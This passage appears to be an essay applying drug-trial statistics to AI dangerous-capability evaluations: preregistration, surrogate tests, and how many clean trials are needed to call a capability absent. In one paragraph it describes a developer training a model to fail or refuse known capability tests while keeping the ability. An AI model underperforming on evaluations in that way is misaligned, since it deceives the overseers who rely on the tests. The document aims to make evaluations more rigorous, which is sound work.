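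The sponsor also fixes the analysis in advance. The protocol sets out its main features, and a separate statistical analysis plan gives the details. After the last patient's last visit, the sponsor's staff do a blind review, checking the data without knowing who took the pill. They might find that one clinic had a faulty monitor and decide to drop its readings. Because they can't tell whether this makes the pill look better, they can't be doing it for that reason. They then finalise the plan before breaking the blind, and record the date of each step so that an outsider can check the order without taking the sponsor's word for it.

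Redefining the primary variable after the blind is broken is "almost always unacceptable", because the resulting biases are hard to assess. Even if the new definition is better and proposed in good faith, nobody can correct for the influence of having seen the results. Sponsors may explore their data, but only analyses planned in the protocol or an amendment count as confirmatory. This prevents a chance finding, such as the good results among women over sixty who took the pill, from being presented as a prediction.

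A benchmark evaluation usually isn't blinded. It has only one group, and the scores appear as the attempts finish, so the evaluator has to complete the plan before the first scored attempt. Evaluators can still imitate the blind review by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the scores to decide how to handle crashed and suspicious runs.

Without a plan, evaluators can choose how to count the results after seeing them. Suppose an agent attacks 50 practice servers once each and retrieves the hidden file from 8 of them. In 2 of those 8 cases, it found a copy that a tester had left on the server by mistake. Another 5 servers crashed, and the agent refused to attack 5 more. The success rate is 16 percent with everything counted, 12 percent if the 2 cases with the stray copy count as failures, 18 percent without the crashed servers, and 20 percent without the crashes and refusals. If the threshold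 is 15 percent, the evaluator can report a result on either side of it without lying. A developer who wants to release the model would prefer to report 12 percent, and an academic who wants attention might prefer 20 percent.

### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold should be fixed, but most current thresholds are verbal descriptions. The table gives the operative words of four of them. The first three come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July, and the fourth from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement about an unreleased model called Astra.

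| Threshold | Operative words | Numbers | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | None | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic: novel weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Only in footnotes about the setting | Whether the model is an adequate substitute |
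| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replace all research staff at costs "within a factor of 5", or "double the rate of progress" | Both | How to measure progress, and what caused the doubling |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber capability | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | None | How many is many, and what counts as hardened |

(A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI's definition has a second branch, for models that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal.)

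The footnotes to CB-2 are more exact than the main text. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the terms of E9(R1), the footnotes specify a population and a control group, but not a variable that a tester could measure or how large the difference has to be.

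The research threshold comes closest to a numerical endpoint. Doubling means making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. The baseline includes the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much AI help. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. But the test also requires it to be "plausible" that automation caused much of the doubling, and reasonable people could disagree about that from the same graph.

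The wording matters because, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused whatever internal work with the model did not meet its new security rules. The company cited several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts, but named no test or score. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had called the lower, High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and found it unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

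Anthropic's policy acknowledges the gap, stating that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, does list some scores that the company considers "notable" for CB-1: 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks, and 0.221, the average of human experts, on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a multiple-choice test with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks and 0.58 on the VCT. In a third test, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, but even the "low concern" level required all 10.

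Anthropic concluded from all this that the model "may cross" CB-1. It had already been treating earlier models as if they had crossed it, so it kept the same kinds of protection in place. This cautious decision made the exact scores less important. But it also meant that the scores were not decision rules, because exceeding a notable score had no fixed consequence.

Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 for qualitative reasons: weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Experts also rated the model's help on a scale fixed in advance, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. These ratings were something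 like a primary variable, but the card gives no rule for turning them into a verdict, such as how many 4s would have meant that the model had crossed the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model probably fell short, but objected that the decision depended too heavily on subjective ratings by what may have been fewer than ten experts.

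The definitions have also moved. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which is good practice and makes it possible to list some of them:

- In 2024 the company replaced the tasks that its policy had specified for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first. It believed that the new tasks were a stronger test.
- In April 2026 it made clear that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities. Readers had pointed out that the old text could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a different quantity and probably an easier one to reach.
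- On 26 May 2026 it revised the CB-2 threshold to match its threat model better.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the last change. The threshold went from covering help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to covering a substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. The system card for a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, came out two days later, so testing of that model was presumably well under way when the wording changed. The new wording may be better, but a drug sponsor who reworded its endpoint at that stage would have to show that nobody involved had seen the results. An outsider can't tell from the log whether early results influenced the change.

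The test itself can also change. Anthropic updated its version of the VCT in 2026 to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic disclosed this and considers the differences unimportant for CB-1, which seems right because every score is more than twice the experts' average. But if the threshold had been 0.57, only Opus 5 would have passed on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one.

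Verbal thresholds are defensible. Drug trials also start from a loosely worded objective, such as finding out whether a pill is safe and effective for high blood pressure, and no regulator expects the objective to contain a number. The protocol then translates it into an endpoint, a population and a test. AI developers have objectives and scores, but usually no published protocol connecting them. Anthropic could keep its CB-2 wording and still write down, before the experts start, that it will treat the model as having crossed the threshold if, say, two of ten raters give it a 4. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes another way to make the decisions easier to follow, by adding graded levels between the two thresholds.

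Fixing these choices before testing is somewhat urgent because evaluations increasingly rely on judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and to a pause if they weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

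### When a test stands in for the real outcome

Patients take blood pressure drugs to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but a trial that waited for those would need far more people and several years. Blood pressure is therefore what E9 calls a surrogate variable, an indirect measure for use when observing the real benefit isn't practical.

E9 gives two reasons for caution about surrogates. A surrogate may fail to predict the outcome that matters, and even one that predicts it well may not give a measure of benefit that doctors can weigh against side effects. According to FDA's edition, many treatments that did very well on a proposed surrogate turned out to harm patients, while others helped patients without changing the surrogate. One example of such harm is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased the number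 of deaths.

Nearly every dangerous-capability evaluation uses a surrogate, because evaluators can't wait for a real attack. The two halves of E9's warning lead to different mistakes here. The result is a false alarm if a model does well on a virology quiz but would be no use to a weapon-maker, and a false clearance if it does badly but could help in some way the quiz doesn't cover. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a low score is reassuring only if success at the test is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task, so the argument fails if there is even one unforeseen way to do the task without passing the test. They think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods no human would think of. They want regulation to make developers state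 such assumptions openly and defend them to outside experts.

E9 lists three grounds for trusting a surrogate, and the VCT is a good benchmark to try them on.

The first criterion is *biological plausibility*, which the VCT meets. Scientists growing a virus do get stuck on practical problems, so a model that can solve them might well help an attacker grow one. However, lack of knowledge may not be what stops most would-be attackers, since they also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

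The next ground is *prognostic value*, meaning evidence from population studies that the surrogate predicts the outcome. Researchers know that people with high blood pressure go on to have more strokes. The equivalent for AI would be a record of many models, their scores, and the harm people did with them, and fortunately there is no such record for biological weapons. The weaker evidence that does exist is discouraging. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT against 0.221 for human experts. If a score meant the same thing for a model as for a person, the model should be far better than a typical virologist. Yet the biologists who worked with it gave it a median of 2 out of 4, and reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. E9 contains a caution that fits this case: a link between surrogate and outcome for one product need not hold for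 a product with a different mode of action. (The ratings are only another surrogate, of course, from a few people judging a broader task.)

The last ground is *evidence from trials* that changing the surrogate produces a corresponding change in the outcome. For the VCT, researchers would have to randomise people to several models with different scores and see whether those given higher-scoring models had more success in a real laboratory. A trial of one model against no model wouldn't be enough, because it would measure the effect at only one score and couldn't show whether success increases with the score.

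The VCT therefore has one of the three grounds, so a high score is a good reason to investigate further, but stopping because of a low score is poorly justified. Anthropic has similar doubts about its DNA-screening test, which it plans to retire. The automatic scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus. Cybersecurity tests are more realistic because a tester can run the same software that a real target runs. Breaking into a copy of a browser is much closer to breaking into the browser on someone's computer than answering a quiz is to making a pathogen.

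### Preregistering an AI evaluation

Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Medicine adopted it early, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, has over half a million entries. Psychology followed after a 2015 replication project, in which 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36 percent of the replications did.

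Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments need preregistration more than psychology experiments do, because an AI researcher can try another prompt in seconds for a few cents and leave no trace of it in the paper. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant first number pull a later estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 combinations. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked combinations to show that models anchor like humans, don't anchor at all, or shift their estimates away from the anchor.

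The range makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. Some of it must come from real differences between the nine models and the five questions, which a careful paper would report anyway. Only the outlier rule is purely a choice of analysis. But when a paper reports just one combination, readers can't tell which kind of choice produced the result, so the argument for fixing these choices before testing still holds.

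Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record, before they start:

- the exact model version, the settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries, with the access date for a model reached over the internet;
- every prompt word for word;
- the pilot history: how many prompts and which models they tried first, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis;
- which analyses are confirmatory and which exploratory, and for the confirmatory ones the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule;
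- what they will do with refused or garbled answers, and which model and prompt will do any automated grading.

They must also attest that data collection hasn't begun. The pilot history has no close counterpart in the E9 rules. It is probably the most useful addition, because an AI evaluator can easily try fifteen prompts, whereas a drug company can't secretly run a trial fifteen times.

For the hacking test, such a plan could define the primary endpoint as the share of 50 servers from which the agent retrieves the file by exploiting the flaw, within its token budget. The evaluator would rerun crashed attempts, and would count refusals as failures only if the claim is about the product with its safeguards on. The model would pass if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is below 15 percent. The evaluator then couldn't report any of the four earlier success rates as the result,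 because the 16, 18 and 20 percent figures count the 2 lucky finds as successes, and the 12 percent figure counts the 5 crashed servers as failures without a second attempt.

Dangerous-capability evaluations probably rarely have a dated plan, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI research venues don't require preregistration, and that the preregistration workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions compared with the main event. There are exceptions. The researchers who ran one wet-laboratory trial with human participants, for example, preregistered their plan and later amended a threshold.

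Most of the evidence that preregistration works comes from psychology, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Reduced bias would explain this pattern, but so could more careful researchers being more likely to preregister.

### Surprises, cheap reruns and training to the test

The argument against preregistering AI experiments is fair for public models and harmless questions, but much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, and others say that open code is enough because anyone can rerun it. But the important tests of dangerous capabilities often use a version of the model without refusals and questions that nobody should publish. Outsiders can't rerun these tests, so they need some other reason to believe the results.

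A more awkward objection is that evaluators *should* search for the prompt that gets the most out of a model, because an attacker will. In psychology, the same search would be a form of cheating. Evaluators can avoid biasing the result by searching on one set of tasks and measuring on another. Suppose twenty prompts all have a true success rate of 10 percent, and the evaluator tries each on 50 tasks. The best of the twenty will score about 18 percent on average, by luck. On fresh tasks, it will average 10 percent. The plan can leave the search unrestricted, as long as it fixes when the search ends and which tasks will be used for the measurement.

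Models sometimes refuse unexpectedly, find loopholes, or turn out to be good at something nobody planned to test, and an evaluator who sticks to the plan regardless will learn less. E9 has always allowed a sponsor to amend the protocol, with a date and a reason, ideally before anyone sees the results by group. Vaccaro's template also allows staged designs that set the rule for changing course in advance. For example, if the pilot accuracy is above 90 percent, the evaluator switches to harder questions from a reserve set. Developers often test several snapshots of a model during training, as Anthropic already does. Evaluators could explore freely on the early snapshots, finalise the plan, and run the confirmatory test on the version for release.

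The restriction on unplanned analyses should also be limited to results that favor clearing a model. E9 is strict to stop a sponsor from claiming a benefit based on a lucky find, and a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold is the equivalent. If a tester finds what looks like a dangerous ability in an unplanned session, the developer should act on it even though the protocol didn't mention it, and the result can block clearance. This will cause some extra false alarms, which a follow-up test with its own plan can resolve.

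The objection that published plans help developers train to the test is harder to answer. Developers have a reason to inflate their scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they gain from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer could therefore train the model to fail or refuse the known tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Publishing the exact prompts would make this easy, and could also give attackers useful material.

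Drug trials have a similar problem with the randomisation list, which stops preventing bias if doctors can predict the next assignment. Under E9, the sponsor or an independent party files the list securely, and the protocol leaves out details that would reveal the assignments. An AI evaluator can likewise publish the endpoint, the decision rule and the method of analysis, none of which helps train a model, and deposit the tasks and prompts with a third party, such as a government institute. The third party records the date and can later confirm that nobody changed them.

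Sealing is less effective when the developer writes the test, because the people who know the tasks then work for the same company as the people who train the model. Keeping the two teams apart would help, and so would having an outside body write some of the tasks. A seal also can't prove that the developer didn't run the test privately before registering it. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie about their pilots, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. There may be a better check for AI. Running a large model normally leaves logs on the developer's servers, and an auditor with access to them could count the attempts made before the plan was sealed.

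## Choosing how many trials are needed to call a capability absent

The hacking test planned in the previous section used 50 practice servers, and the model would pass if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate was below 15 percent. With an exact interval, the model passes only if it breaks into at most 2 of the 50 servers. A model whose true success rate is 5 percent, a third of the threshold, would pass only 54 percent of the time. This calculation needs no data, so the evaluator could have known before the first attempt that 50 servers are too few.

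E9 addresses the same problem in its rules for noninferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at worst slightly less effective than an established one. The sponsor fixes a margin in advance, as in an equivalence trial, but the confidence interval has to stay within the margin only on the side where the new drug is worse. FDA's edition also calls for a margin smaller than the benefit the established drug showed in earlier trials, because otherwise a drug that did nothing might pass.

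The FDA's edition of ICH E9 describes noninferiority trials as "not conservative in nature". Careless work tends to obscure real differences between treatment groups, which hurts a sponsor trying to show that a drug works but helps one trying to show that it is not much worse than another drug. Tests meant to show that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability have the same weakness, because a broken tool or a grader that misses correct answers lowers the model's score.

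### Why "no significant difference" cannot clear a model

An evaluator might compare a new model with an older one already on the market and report no significant difference. Suppose the older model breaks into 2 of 50 servers and the new one into 6. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.27, which is far from significant. It means that two equally capable models would differ at least this much 27 percent of the time. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points lower for the new model to 20 points higher, so the new model could be much better at breaking into servers.

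Smaller tests make this false reassurance easier to get. With 10 servers per model, even a difference between 0 and 4 successes isn't statistically significant (p = 0.087). A developer who relied on this method would have a reason to test as little as possible.

Detecting a modest difference takes a lot of data. In an example with plausible but invented variances, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that a benchmark needed about 969 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Detecting a change in rare events takes even more data. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in harmful outputs from 1 percent to 0.5 percent requires about 3,679 prompts per model. Eight published safety test suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, had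 a 15 to 59 percent chance of detecting that fall.

To call a capability absent, an evaluator only needs to show that one model's success rate is below some limit. This takes far fewer attempts than comparing that rate with another.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

The rule-out test starts from the assumption that the model's true success rate $p$ is at or above some threshold rate $p_0$. The evaluator runs $n$ independent attempts, and all of them fail. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. Among the dangerous values of $p$, the chance is highest at $p_0$ itself, so the risk of false clearance is at most $(1-p_0)^n$. To keep it to 5 percent, the evaluator needs

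$$(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}\approx\frac{3}{p_0}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-p_0)$ is close to $-p_0$ when $p_0$ is small. Doctors know it as the rule of three. After $n$ patients without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites emergency-medicine researchers who in 1997 recommended the rule and exact intervals because the usual approximations can fail when an event is rare or hasn't happened.

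| Success rate to exclude | Clean attempts needed, 5% risk of false clearance | Clean attempts needed, 2.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

The middle and last columns reflect two uses of "95 percent confidence." The last column uses a two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so requiring its upper end to be below the threshold is a stricter test than the one in the middle column. Evaluators can use either test if they state their choice in the plan.

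Fifty clean attempts are therefore weak evidence about anything rare. For example, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when their tools occasionally break, using tools that failed at random at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At the three rarest rates, none of the 90 groups of up to 50 trials contained a tool failure. The formula above predicts that about 88 of the 90 would contain none, but on a graph the result looked the same as an effect that had really disappeared.

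The textbook confidence interval doesn't work when a model fails every trial. Evaluators usually calculate it as the observed success rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ and $n$ is the number of trials. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. After 20 failures in 20 trials, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

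In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem by simulating thousands of benchmarks with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. This average understates the problem for evaluators trying to show that a capability is absent, because the simulated true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and the method is least reliable near the extremes, including the near-zero rates that matter to these evaluators. If the true rate is 1 percent, 100 attempts produce no successes 37 percent of the time, and the interval misses the true rate whenever that happens.

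Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior belief about the success rate and updates it. They consider the exact interval, which the table uses, wider than necessary. That is good advice for most benchmarks, but the exact interval seems the better choice for a rule-out test. A one-sided Wilson interval would exclude a 1 percent success rate after 268 clean attempts, when the actual risk of false clearance is 6.8 percent, above the nominal 5 percent. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely needs 298 clean attempts, one fewer than the exact method.

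### Leaving room for a success

A rule that allows no successes is simple, but it fails many models whose true success rate is well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the threshold, produces no successes in 299 attempts about 74 percent of the time ($0.999^{299}$), so the rule gives a false alarm the other 26 percent of the time.

Allowing one success reduces the false alarms, at the price of more attempts. The evaluator now has to add the chance of exactly one success to the chance of none:

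$$(1-p_0)^n+n\,p_0(1-p_0)^{n-1}\le 0.05$$

For a threshold of 1 percent this takes 473 attempts.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to exclude 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. An evaluator who plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and then runs 174 more to try to meet the second row's criterion gives a dangerous model two chances to pass. If the model's true success rate is 1 percent, the risk of wrongly clearing it rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

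FDA's edition of E9 states that a noninferiority trial will be too small if the sponsor assumes the two drugs are equally good when the new one is slightly worse. An evaluator makes the same mistake by planning for a model that never succeeds. Such a model always passes the 299-attempt test, so the calculated power is 100% under that assumption. E9 recommends stating the assumed rate in the protocol, justifying it, and calculating how the sample size would change if it were wrong.

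The last column of the table shows that a model fairly close to the threshold is hard to clear. A model at half the threshold rate usually triggers a false alarm even with 628 attempts. More attempts would help, but the number needed rises steeply as the model's rate approaches the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded that the closer test results are to the threshold, the less confidence one should have in an argument that the system is too weak to be dangerous.

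Testers can often save attempts by checking the results as they come in. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided test with exact error rates. It also presents a sequential version, based on the sequential probability ratio test, that gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

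In such a test with a 1 percent threshold, the evaluator could pick a clearly acceptable success rate, say 0.1 percent, and after each trial divide the probability of all the results so far at that rate by their probability at 1 percent. Each failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success is ten times less likely at the lower rate, so it divides the ratio by 10. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 20, and stops without clearing it if the ratio falls to 0.1.

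A model that never succeeds reaches the passing threshold of 20 after 332 attempts, and each success raises the number of failures it needs by about 254. The risk of false clearance stays below 5 percent. By my calculation, a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes about 96 percent of the time and needs about 410 attempts on average, compared with 628 for the fixed test with similar power.

The saving is only an average, and an unlucky run can take longer than 628 attempts.

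Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were statistically underpowered for the policy claims that went with them. Since developers rarely state a threshold as a success rate, this finding depends partly on how one translates their claims into numbers. The basic arithmetic leaves little room for dispute, though: no clean result from fewer than 59 attempts can exclude even a 5 percent success rate. (The paper also corrects for testing several capabilities at once, a problem that the next section takes up.)

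### Which success rate to exclude

The formulas give a sample size for any threshold rate, but they don't determine what that rate should be. Drug regulators have had to choose such numbers, and two of their choices are useful examples.

FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the American edition of ICH's guideline E1, covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. A sponsor should normally have given the drug to about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the guideline treats this as reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3 percent. This figure follows from the rule of three. By the same rule, observing no events in 300 people would exclude rates above 1 percent, and observing none in 1,500 would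 exclude rates above 0.2 percent.

Under E1, sponsors are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The guideline calls for more patients in some cases, such as when animal studies or similar drugs have raised a specific concern, or when the drug's benefit is small. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists the guideline as the current version.

These numbers are a reasonable compromise between statistics and practicality for drugs. A side effect that strikes 1 patient in 2,000 harms those patients, and doctors can report it once the drug is on sale. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required surveillance after approval. An attacker using an AI model, however, can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, which may be all the attacker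 needs.

The threshold rate for a capability test should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. Suppose that number is $k$, and the evaluator wants to exclude a chance of $r$ or more that at least one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the threshold rate satisfies $(1-p_0)^k=1-r$, and the number of clean attempts needed is

$$n\ge k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

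To exclude a 10 percent chance of success, the evaluator has to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. For an attacker who can try 100 times, that comes to 2,844. This is practical for a short hacking task that runs on a server, but hopeless for an experiment that takes a laboratory several weeks. (The attacker in the laboratory can't try 100 times either, which helps.)

FDA's other choice of numbers concerned the risk that diabetes drugs might harm the heart. FDA approves these drugs for lowering blood sugar, but heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, and FDA worried that some of the drugs might make it worse. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked sponsors to compare cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients on the new drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval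 for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, which excludes an 80 percent increase in risk. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the sponsor could sell the drug but generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

The stricter margin was much more expensive. A standard approximation for the number of cardiovascular events needed, with equal groups, 90 percent power and a drug that adds no risk, is

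$$\text{events}\approx\frac{4\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{(\ln \text{margin})^2}$$

A margin of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a margin of 1.3 requires about 611. If 2 patients in 100 have an event each year, observing 611 events takes roughly 30,000 patient-years of treatment.

FDA added that staying within the margin might not be enough. An estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8, because a trial precise enough to give that result would indicate that the drug increases the risk. Similarly, in a large capability test, a model that succeeds in 20 of 3,000 attempts passes a 1 percent rule-out test even though it clearly has the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a success conclusively shows what a system can do, and so sets a lower bound on its abilities. The developer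 could honestly report that the model rarely succeeds, but not that the capability is absent.

FDA later dropped the diabetes margins. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the 2008 guidance, reported that none of the completed cardiovascular trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), and that some had found a lower risk. In 2018, an advisory committee had wanted FDA to pay attention to other kinds of heart trouble, and wanted follow-up trials only where a drug's own data raised a concern. Instead of margins, the draft asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. When it announced the change, FDA (2020) said the earlier trials had provided reassuring information for millions of patients.

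The two-stage margin is worth copying for AI. A developer could exclude a fairly high success rate before a small, closely monitored release, and a much lower one before a general release. A model whose weights anyone can download would have to meet the strict margin before release. The decision to drop the margins is a weaker precedent because FDA had a decade of clean results from broadly comparable drugs, whereas each new AI model is usually more capable than the ones that passed before it.

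### Repeated attempts at the same task

All of these sample sizes assume that the attempts are independent, which is seldom true in agent tests. An evaluator who needs 299 attempts but has only 30 tasks will probably run each task ten times, and a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ the correlation between two attempts at the same task, then

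$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the design effect is 5.5, so 300 attempts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Zero successes would then exclude success rates above about 5 percent, instead of the 1 percent that 300 independent attempts would exclude.

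Kaur cautions that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-success formula is a rough shortcut, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of a clean result. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a spread of possible rates. For 30 tasks with ten failures each, the choice of method matters quite a lot:

| Assumption about the ten attempts at each task | Highest average success rate still compatible with 0 of 300 |
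|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% |
| Correlation 0.5, beta-binomial model | 3.4% |
| Correlation 0.5, treated as 55 independent attempts | 5.3% |
| Always the same outcome | 9.5% |

A more basic problem is that a test with no successes contains no information about $\rho$, since every result is the same. The clustered standard errors that Miller introduced to many AI evaluators in 2024 can't help either. They correct for groups of related questions by adding up how far the scores within a group deviate together from the average, and when every trial fails, no score deviates.

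For ordinary benchmarks, the correction is well worth making. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the uncorrected one. The questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes clustered intervals easy to compute. But Bowyer and colleagues found that on small simulated benchmarks, clustered intervals too contained the true rate less often than they should. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters directly produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size.

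If the correlation can't be estimated from a clean test, it has to be estimated from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether this works. In GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school maths problem by changing details in a template, the correlation between variants was 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only 0.037.

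Qiu then compared tests of 100 maths problems. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of problems when they came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. In the 10-template test, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Widening the intervals using a correlation estimated from separate pilot questions raised that share to between 93 and 98 percent across the designs that drew many problems from few templates.

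The method did worse on the score that matters most for a persistent attacker, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For the most concentrated test, even the widened intervals contained the right answer only 76 percent of the time. Qiu's software results also came from systems that solved between 10 and 90 percent of the tasks, so a correlation taken from them may not hold for a model that almost never succeeds.

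The cautious alternative is to count tasks instead of attempts. If the model fails all ten attempts at each of 30 independent tasks, the evaluator can rule out that it would solve 9.5 percent or more of such tasks within ten attempts, however correlated the attempts at each task are. To rule out 5 percent, the evaluator needs 59 different tasks. Extra attempts at the same task still give the model more chances to show what it can do, but they don't increase the number of tasks.

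In expert red-teaming, a tester who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has in Kaur's view completed only one trial. A second trial would require a different tester to start over without the first tester's notes.

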